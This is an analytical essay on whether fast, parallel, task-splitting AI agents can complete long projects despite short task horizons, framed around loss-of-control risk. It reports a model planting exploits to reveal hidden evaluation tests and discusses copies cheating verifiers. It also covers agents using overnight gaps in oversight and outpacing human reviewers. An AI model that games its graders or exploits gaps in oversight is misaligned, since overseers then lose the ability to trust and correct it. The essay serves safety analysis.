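# Speed, parallel copies and task decomposition as substitutes for long task horizons in AI agents

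## Task horizons and three ways to do long work without one

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and working loop. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own tools and context (the text it can take into account at one time). Evaluators often rate agents by their task horizon. This is the task length, measured in human expert working time, at which they predict that one agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

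A task horizon measures what one agent can do alone. But a developer can run many instances of the same model at once, each faster than a person, and give each a small piece of a large project, much as a firm does with its staff. A group of agents may therefore be able to finish projects well beyond the horizon of any member. If some of those projects are dangerous, a modest horizon is less reassuring than it looks. How much less depends on how well speed, copies and decomposition (splitting a task into subtasks that separate instances can complete) can substitute for a long horizon.

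### How METR measures a horizon

The measure in its current form comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes an engineer about three seconds. A longer one, which takes eight hours, is to write custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies.

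METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure, with the pass mark set near human performance where a task had a sliding score. Finally they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

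$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are fitted for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to handle in terms of the odds of success, which are (*h*/*t*) raised to the power *β*.

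METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its running results, states that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and look fewer things up. A later METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. METR does not report elapsed time, the clock time from the start of a task to its end, because it varies too much with the harness and with the company serving the model.

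In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained why it measures tasks by length even though many short problems are very hard. The aim was to factor out expertise and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein was careful not to claim too much for this reading, but it explains why people treat the horizon as a measure of agency more than of cleverness.

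The 50% success rate partly reflects which tasks an agent can do at all. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps with the mixed third but probably does little for the tasks it always fails.

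The human times also depend on how well the person knows the project. METR's professionals start each task with little context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a 40-hour horizon could mean two to eight hours of work for somebody who knows the project. The domain matters at least as much. According to the later METR note, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

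### The figures in late 2026

METR last updated its chart on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizons of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human working week. The horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with the 207 days (about seven months) that the 2025 paper found for the period since 2019.

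"About a working week" is a rounded press figure, and any such number is very uncertain. Human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal reports, because timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

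The same multiple of task length also adds different amounts of difficulty at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

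The new suite replaced one that had become too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite that January and re-estimated 14 models, the new horizons generally fell inside the old confidence intervals, so changing the tasks did little to undermine the earlier results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This was close to the suite's limit, since by May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on it was unreliable.

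Longer tasks address the ceiling but leave two other difficulties, cheating and judgment. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than for any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that could not be marked automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. With only a few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

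Some critics think the whole scale overstates the models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. These measurements are not like-for-like, because a colleague's research request is rarely as well specified as a benchmark task. But that difference is Naam's point, and a dangerous project would not be well specified either. A horizon of a working week is best read as applying to clean, checkable software tasks.

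### Work that METR leaves out on purpose

METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few buried facts does not count as a long task either, because anyone could divide either job among many people, or many AI instances, without losing anything. METR's model of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

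The rule makes sense for a metric of how much connected work one agent can manage. Without it, a model could get a very long horizon by repeating an easy task many times. The metric therefore excludes divisible work by design. Given enough instances, an agent with a one-hour horizon could complete a million hours of divisible work and still be rated at one hour.

METR excludes work that people can split *trivially*, but most large projects lie somewhere between the pile of mathematics problems and the debugging job. Different people can write parts of a sizeable software system at the same time, but only after somebody has done the real work of settling how the parts fit together. According to the METR note on limitations, all the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most of the months-long tasks that people do require collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of several years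 would mean. At those lengths, the human side of the comparison is usually a team as well.

### Why long horizons worry people, and the argument from substitutes

People read long horizons as a sign of loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. Kwa and colleagues give two examples of what sufficiently capable systems might do: develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons autonomously, or replicate and adapt outside human control. Either would take many steps, with setbacks and no helpful person to correct the agent. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour's worth of work has to return to a person, who then has a chance to notice what it is doing. The failures that METR examined are consistent with this. Of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the model repeated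 actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs by the later model o1. Getting past an obstacle without help is part of what lengthens a horizon, and an agent working against its overseers would need the same ability. Rein added that the threats METR worries about most depend on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, the fields most of its tasks come from.

If a long horizon is a warning sign, it is tempting to treat a short one as an all-clear. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

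1. The projects that would give AI systems dangerous autonomy are long. A human expert would need hundreds or thousands of hours for one of them.
2. Speed, many copies or decomposition can complete long projects even when no single agent has a long horizon.
3. So a short single-agent horizon does not rule out dangerous projects.

The conclusion is modest because it allows that a short horizon lowers the risk, and agents with longer horizons presumably make better team members too. It depends little on the first premise, because if some dangerous projects are short, a single agent may manage them without the substitutes. It depends almost entirely on the second premise, which as stated is clearly true of some long projects, such as the 1,000 mathematics problems, and false of others. The argument works only if the dangerous projects are among those the substitutes can complete, which is an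 empirical question. Dividing a project well may also take the very skill the agents lack, in which case whoever divides it would still need a long horizon.

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several forms that a greater-than-human intellect could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster; at ten thousand times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom observed that collectives do best on problems that break readily into parts, where the members can work on the parts in parallel and check each solution on its own. Copies and decomposition both descend from this second form.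 (Bostrom's remaining form, quality superintelligence, is a mind that is better rather than faster or more numerous.)

Bostrom's fast mind is by definition as capable as a person, so it can finish a year-long project, only sooner. The important difference with current agents is that a short horizon is not caused by a lack of time. If an agent tends to lose track of a long task, a faster version will lose track of it sooner. But the argument from substitutes requires much less than Bostrom's did. The group only has to finish a project that none of its members could finish alone, not outperform humanity.

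### A 2,000-hour project

Suppose a project needs 2,000 hours of human expert work, about a year for one person, and the available agent has a horizon of 40 hours. Both numbers are made up, although 40 hours is close to the working week mentioned in reports of METR's update.

The logistic curve gives a rough idea of how this agent would fare alone. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86, and the formula then gives these success rates:

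| Length of task (expert hours) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 3% |

The table is less reliable at its ends than in the middle, because the slope comes from models of 2025 and earlier, the curve has only two adjustable parameters, and no suite contains enough tasks to measure success rates near 0% or 100% precisely. Still, 3% is a reasonable rough estimate of an agent's success rate on a project fifty times its horizon. A fiftyfold increase in horizon takes between five and six doublings. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, single agents would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in about 20 months; at the older pace of one doubling every 207 days, it would take a little over three years. If the substitutes worked, groups of agents could do projects of that length sooner, perhaps already.

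Decomposition gives the agent shorter tasks, which the table shows it completes more reliably. If the project is cut into 250 eight-hour pieces, the agent succeeds at four in five, so about 50 pieces would come back wrong and something would have to find them. If it is cut into 2,000 one-hour pieces, about 80 would be expected to fail, but each failure would waste an hour instead of a day. These estimates assume that somebody can cut the project that finely and that each piece is as self-contained as a METR task.

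Extra copies can work on separate pieces in parallel. Fifty instances could in principle share the project at 40 expert hours each, if no piece had to wait for another. The total hours don't show whether the work can be divided this way, since a 2,000-hour project might be a thousand unrelated repairs or one long chain of experiments.

Greater speed shortens the time an agent spends on a project but doesn't make it more likely to finish. An agent ten times as fast as an expert would get through work that takes the expert 2,000 hours in 200 hours, a little over eight days without a break, but its chance of finishing the project alone would still be about 3%.

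## Speed: turning human hours into elapsed hours

An agent ten times as fast as an expert gets through 2,000 hours of work in 200 hours only if every one of those hours speeds up, and on most projects some don't. A programmer spends part of the day thinking, reading and writing, and part of it waiting for a compiler, an experiment, a download or a colleague's reply. A faster agent shortens the first part but not the second:

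$$T_{\text{elapsed}} = \frac{H}{s} + W$$

*H* is the time a human spends thinking, reading and writing, and *W* is the time spent waiting. The speedup *s* is the agent's serial speed relative to a human expert's, where serial speed is how fast one instance completes steps that must be done in order.

Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 hours are spent thinking and 400 are spent waiting. At 20 times human speed, the project takes 80 + 400 = 480 hours, so it finishes 4.2 times faster than it would with the expert. It can't finish more than five times faster at any speed, because the 400 hours of waiting remain.

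| Serial speed | Elapsed hours | Times faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 720 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 480 | 4.2 |
| 125 | 413 | 4.8 |
| no limit | 400 | 5 |

The agent's advantage is larger in calendar time because it can run around the clock. A person takes about a year to work 2,000 hours, while the agent can run for 480 hours in 20 days. Even at human speed, an agent running continuously would finish the 2,000 hours of work in 12 weeks.

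But people also schedule their waiting outside working hours. A researcher who starts an experiment in the evening and reads the result the next morning spends only a few minutes of working time on it, while an agent has to wait all night. If the project includes 50 such runs of 12 hours each, they increase the agent's total from 480 hours to 1,080, or 45 days. A tally of human working hours leaves those nights out, so it can badly understate *W* for experimental work. The agent can use some of the wait to work on parts of the project that don't depend on the result, if there are any.

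### A test on whole tasks

In August 2026 OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on much faster chips from Cerebras, which gives a rough test of the formula. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the new service runs the model at up to 750 output tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, up to 14 times the standard rate. Cerebras (2026) states that the model's weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as on the standard service.

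Whole tasks sped up less than token generation did. The fast version finished 5.6 times faster on a sample of professional tasks, such as work on legal, financial and engineering documents, and 6.9 times faster on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of reasoning across many disciplines.

If the tokens came 14 times faster, the formula implies that about 12% of the original running time on the professional tasks, and 8% on the exam questions, did not speed up. The true shares are smaller if the average speedup was below 14. With 12% fixed, the professional tasks would run less than nine times faster than on the standard service even if generation were instant. These are a chip vendor's own measurements, on tasks that are mostly reading and writing. A project that trains models or compiles large programs would have a larger fixed share.

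### Tokens per second and tokens per task

The time an agent spends thinking and writing is the number of tokens it needs divided by the number it generates per second. Both vary a lot between models, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models on a common set of evaluations called the Intelligence Index. Its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that OpenAI's model used 54 million tokens on the index, compared with a median of 73 million for comparable models. Astra still took 19.2 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.6, presumably because many of the others generate tokens faster than Astra's measured 71 per second.

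An agent can save as much time by generating less text and taking fewer steps as by running on a faster chip. In simulations of computer use reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. Sol's standard rate is roughly 54 tokens per second by OpenAI's figures, only a quarter below Astra's, so most of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens or steps. The harness also affects speed. Astra with an updated harness completed web-browsing tasks 1.9 times faster than the existing Sol set-up.

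METR's "several times faster" reflects both kinds of saving, since METR attributes it to agents writing code faster and taking fewer actions. The same model's speed can differ by a factor of up to 14 between two services, which shows why METR gives no exact figure. The phrase describes the whole task, including waiting, so it isn't an estimate of *s*. It also excludes time lost on failed runs, because it covers only completed tasks.

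### Why speed competes with copies

To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from memory. In a small example from Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), an Nvidia A100 chip takes about 330 microseconds to read half a gigabyte of weights, but only 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic for a single request, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

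The remedy is batching, or processing many requests together so that they share each reading of the weights. With 256 requests in the batch, the same step takes about 400 microseconds. Each request runs about a fifth slower than it would alone, but the chip produces about 200 times as much text.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the general rule for a model that fits on one chip and reads short texts:

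$$t_{\text{token}} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

*N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *B* the rate at which the chip reads memory, *b* the number of requests in the batch and *C* the arithmetic operations per second. While the first term is larger, the provider can add requests without slowing the others. The two terms are equal at a batch of *pC*/2*B*, which is about 300 for Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision. Beyond that point, each extra request slows all the others without lowering the cost per request. So a provider can run a few hundred instances for almost the same cost as one, but running an instance very fast usually means running far fewer copies.

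Running a model faster than one chip's memory allows requires splitting it across several chips. Steinhardt derived a favorable tradeoff between speed and the number of parallel copies. If the block of weights on each chip shrinks by a factor of *k* along both sides, and the batch also shrinks by *k*, each chip has 1/*k*³ as much arithmetic to do. The chip is only 1/*k* as efficient on such small pieces, so it finishes in 1/*k*² of the time. A provider could therefore replace *k*³ copies with one copy that is *k*² times as fast, and total output would fall only by a factor of *k*.

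Steinhardt knowingly left out the delay in sending messages between chips. When Erdil included it, the exchange rate no longer held. After each multiplication, the chips have to combine their partial results. Even a tiny message takes microseconds, and combining the results takes longer when more chips take part. Past some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower.

Based on a published guess at its design, GPT-4 would reach its top speed of 106 tokens per second on 460 H100s. Across the five models Erdil examined, the top speed was only 1.6 to 2 times the speed a provider would choose for customers who already value speed highly. Other techniques offer modest gains. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which can roughly double speed at the same cost.

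Commercial prices also seem to buy less speed than Steinhardt's rule predicts. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model with up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* it costs twice the standard price for that model. The rule would give four times the speed at twice the cost, though the comparison is loose because the price Anthropic charges isn't its cost. Fast mode does little to shorten the delay before the first token of each reply, so an agent that makes many short calls speeds up by less than 2.5 times.

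The biggest recent gains have come from different hardware. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model's weights in memory beside the processing cores. It puts different layers of the model on different wafers, so only intermediate results travel between them. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, was measured at 981 tokens per second on this hardware. That was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest cloud provider using ordinary graphics chips, and 23 times the median.

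### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) predicted the speed and number of copies of a leading model in 2030. It assumed that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute. GPT-4 roughly matched that speed in April 2023, when Steinhardt's collaborator measured it at 493 tokens per minute. The median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. At *k* = 5, the exchange rate raised the median to 125 times human speed at five times the cost.

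A company with enough chips to train a model can use them afterwards to run a great many copies of it. The computation used to train GPT-3 would have been enough for about 3,400 years of thinking at the human rate. Steinhardt projected the growth of training budgets and datasets to 2030 and estimated 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. These are years of round-the-clock thinking, so each contains more than four working years of 2,000 hours.

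At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would get through all this in 2.4 months. At 125 times human speed the same chips would run 14,400 copies, each finishing a year's work in three days. (Some versions of the post give 360,000 copies, an arithmetic slip that Steinhardt acknowledged in the comments.)

Generation speeds in 2026 have already passed the median forecast. The table converts them using Steinhardt's human rate. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets refreshed* provides the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model with downloadable weights. The figure for standard GPT-5.6 Sol follows from OpenAI's factor of 14.

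| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 118 |

Ordinary services are already faster than Steinhardt expected for 2030, and the fastest are close to the 125-fold figure, although their speed comes from new chips rather than from spreading a model over more of the old ones. Steinhardt also guessed that the 2030 model would work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. The current horizon of about a working week on clean software tasks roughly matches that guess, four years early.

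The last column of the table is less reliable than the middle one. The study behind the 380 words per minute found that people think in fragments, which would come to about 4,200 words per minute if written out as full sentences. On that basis Astra would be slightly slower than a person. Models also spend many tokens on things a person would leave unsaid. On the other hand, models write code and carefully argued prose as fast as anything else, while people write both far more slowly than they can think. METR's "several times faster" is vague, but it is based on finished tasks, so it is the safer guide for an agent on a standard service.

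### More attempts, but not better ones

Anthropic states that fast mode does not change the model's capabilities, and Cerebras says the same of Ultrafast. The added speed lets an agent retry sooner. At 20 times human speed and with no waiting, an attempt at a 40-hour task takes two hours, so an agent can make a dozen attempts in a day.

This helps much less for the 2,000-hour project. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 3% chance of success per attempt, so it would need about 33 attempts on average. At 20 days each, they would take nearly two years, longer than the human expert needs. The estimate also assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently and that something can recognise the successful one.

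Speed is more useful when it allows corrections within an attempt. If each round of a debugging job takes a person 30 minutes of thought and a five-minute test, the person completes about 14 rounds in an eight-hour day. An agent that thinks 20 times as fast finishes a round in 6.5 minutes and completes more than 220 in 24 hours, with the test taking up most of each round.

OpenAI's researchers report that they used to launch a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, and that they now see this loop shortening to several rounds within a working day. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that running subtasks in parallel shortens the rounds further. None of this helps an agent that misreads its test results or forgets what it has already tried.

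### Less time for people to respond

Speed matters most for safety when an agent has a deadline, and it has one whenever the people responsible for it can notice what it is doing and stop it. If nobody checks the logs for 12 hours overnight, an agent working at human speed does 12 hours of work. At 20 times human speed, it does 240 hours of work, or six working weeks, if it never has to wait. With the mix of thinking and waiting in the 2,000-hour project, it does 50 hours. An attack that would take a human intruder weeks, with many chances for somebody to spot it, could finish overnight.

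This problem remains even when the horizon is modest. The elapsed time an agent needs to do a horizon's worth of work is its horizon divided by its speed. For a 40-hour horizon, this is eight hours at five times human speed, two hours at 20 times, and less than half an hour at 90 times. Steinhardt likewise concluded from the forecast that a model able to run for several human-equivalent days at five times human speed needs human oversight every several hours.

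People can't realistically read everything the agent writes at these speeds. Steinhardt uses a human reading speed of about 300 words per minute, or roughly 400 tokens. At that rate, it would take 11 people reading without a pause to keep up with one instance of GPT-6 Astra, and more than 110 to keep up with one Ultrafast instance.

Overseers can use fast models too. When an alert goes off, OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast to read logs, trace the fault and help prepare a fix, but they remain responsible for judgment and deployment. The conversion formula also applies to overseers, and the minutes or hours a person spends deciding what to do count toward *W*, a step that an agent acting without permission doesn't have.

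Commenters on Steinhardt's post debated the same point about cyberattacks. Some expected defenders to gain more, since they can run the same models on their own software first and fix what they find. Others replied that many owners are slow to install fixes and some products have no process for installing them. I find the second group more persuasive about the near term, because finding bugs faster doesn't protect a router that nobody updates.

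The formula also suggests requiring a person to approve certain steps as a countermeasure. The wait for approval adds to *W*, and faster chips cannot shorten it. This requirement only slows agents that cannot get around it.

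## Independent copies: many attempts and wide searches

At 20 times human speed, one attempt at the 2,000-hour project takes 80 hours of thinking and 400 hours of waiting, or 20 days in total. An agent needs about 33 attempts on average, which would take nearly two years one after another, but 33 copies could make them all at once in 20 days. This is the simplest way to use many copies, because they don't need to communicate with each other.

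If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*) raised to the power *k*. So

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.1, twenty copies have an 88% chance of at least one success. With *p* = 0.03, as in the 2,000-hour project, a hundred copies have a 95% chance, so by this calculation, running an agent a hundred times can make it reliable even if it nearly always fails on a single run.

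### Why the formula overstates the gain

The formula is correct for a single task whose *p* is known. Evaluators usually know only the average success rate over many tasks, and the formula gives too high an answer when they use that average as *p*.

METR's split of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon (a third always solved, a third never, a third with mixed results) shows how large the error can be. Suppose that GPT-5's chance is 50% on every task in the mixed third. Ten attempts at each task then solve

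$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0+\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1-0.5^{10}\right)\approx 67\%$$

of the tasks. The average success rate is also 50%, and putting that into the formula gives 99.9%.

| Attempts per task | Formula with the average rate | Thirds counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

This illustration uses a 2025 model and an assumed 50%, but Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper bound whenever difficulty varies between tasks. Extra attempts are wasted on the easy tasks and barely help with the hard ones. In Iyengar (2026), *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a small 2024 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% after ten tries. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved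 44 of the 128 problems.

With more attempts, an agent may solve some of the tasks in METR's "always failed" third. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs about half the time. If the agent had a 10% chance on every task in that third, it would solve 88% of all the tasks when given ten attempts at each.

Older research found many such tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. But Bay and Yearick show that, under a common model of how difficulty varies, each halving of the remaining failures multiplies the number of attempts needed instead of adding a fixed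 number. Some tasks also remain unsolved. Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, that none of 175 submitted systems solved.

The 3% for the 2,000-hour project is an average too. It could mean a 3% chance on every project of that length, or near-certain success on 3% of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred copies attempting each project would finish 95% of the projects in the first case and 3% in the second. Single-run success rates can't distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator has to repeat the same long tasks many times.

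### Scored tasks

On many tasks an attempt earns a score instead of a pass or fail, and what matters is the best score among the copies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 independent agents for 12 hours on each of 12 such tasks, including speeding up graphics-processor code and formalising a mathematical proof. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* copies is approximately

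$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

for large *N*. This grows very slowly. The exact values are about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 copies, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. In the experiment, 50 agents already achieved 81–100% of the gain that 100 achieved.

The gain also depends on how much the copies vary. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored high, but its results varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. If that is typical of strong models, independent retries will become less useful as models improve, at least on tasks where they already score well.

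Running independent copies worked better than giving one agent more time in the one task where Wang and colleagues compared them. An agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, so the best of two six-hour runs beat one twelve-hour run. (Agents that shared their findings did even better on most of the tasks.) When an agent has stopped making progress, starting over seems to help more than continuing.

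### Finding the attempt that worked

A hundred finished attempts are of little use without a verifier to identify the good one. A verifier is a test, proof checker or judge that determines whether a piece of work is correct.

Brown and colleagues showed how much depends on it. As they went from 100 attempts per mathematics problem to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Without an answer key, their best method of choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. They tried taking the most common answer and taking the one that a separate scoring model liked best. Bay and Yearick explain why voting stalls: with more attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. (Voting works better on very small steps, where the most common answer usually is right.)

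Agents also have trouble picking the right attempt on longer tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. When the agents made four attempts instead of one, the chance that at least one was right rose by about half, but they often failed to pick the right one. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the agents' work than the agents themselves were.

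A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work puts a ceiling on the whole method. If it accepts a correct attempt with probability *τ* and a wrong one with probability *f*, then the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}$$

The number of copies doesn't appear in this expression, so more copies can't raise it. For the 2,000-hour project, with *p* = 3%, if a verifier accepts all correct results and 5% of wrong ones, only 38% of the accepted results would be correct. Reaching 97% would require a verifier that accepts only one in a thousand wrong results. Longer tasks have a lower *p*, so they need stricter verifiers, and I expect strict verifiers to be harder to build for them.

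Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming exercises with limited tests. Once they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. A proof checker avoids the problem because it doesn't accept wrong proofs, so an agent can keep trying until one passes.

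Stronger models make fixed tests less reliable. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed one benchmark's basic tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. Adding judges doesn't always help either, since a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

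Many copies can also find ways to cheat the verifier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of selecting a rare exploit depends on its probability per attempt and the number of attempts. If one attempt in a hundred cheats, a hundred attempts include at least one cheat 63% of the time, and a selector that uses only the score may well choose it. Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found that cheating was rare and did not increase significantly with selection. But in that study a model chose between possible next actions based on how much progress they seemed to make, which gives cheats less of an advantage than choosing by the final score would.

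### Copies that make the same choices

Copies of one model often approach a project in the same way, whereas thirty people would approach it in many different ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. Over half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects hit similar failures.

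Copies can make identical choices and still be independent, as the formula assumes. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of a small model, its success rate on a given problem barely changed between them, as one would expect from independent attempts. But in the same data, 256 answers to a problem typically included only about 13 different ones. So *p* is often close to 0 or 1, and if the usual approach fails, most copies fail. This probably partly explains METR's "always" and "never" thirds.

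Mixing models helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one pairing that Iyengar examined, adding a second model raised success by 1.6 percentage points, instead of the 5 expected from independent failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

A simpler way to make copies vary is to give them different instructions. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the researchers gave each of nine copies a slightly different starting point so they wouldn't pursue near-identical ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes part of the evidence that models all write alike, and shows that prompting reliably raises measured variety. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will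 have different contexts and won't all be the same model. The branch names are therefore closer to a worst case than a typical one.

### A search for software flaws

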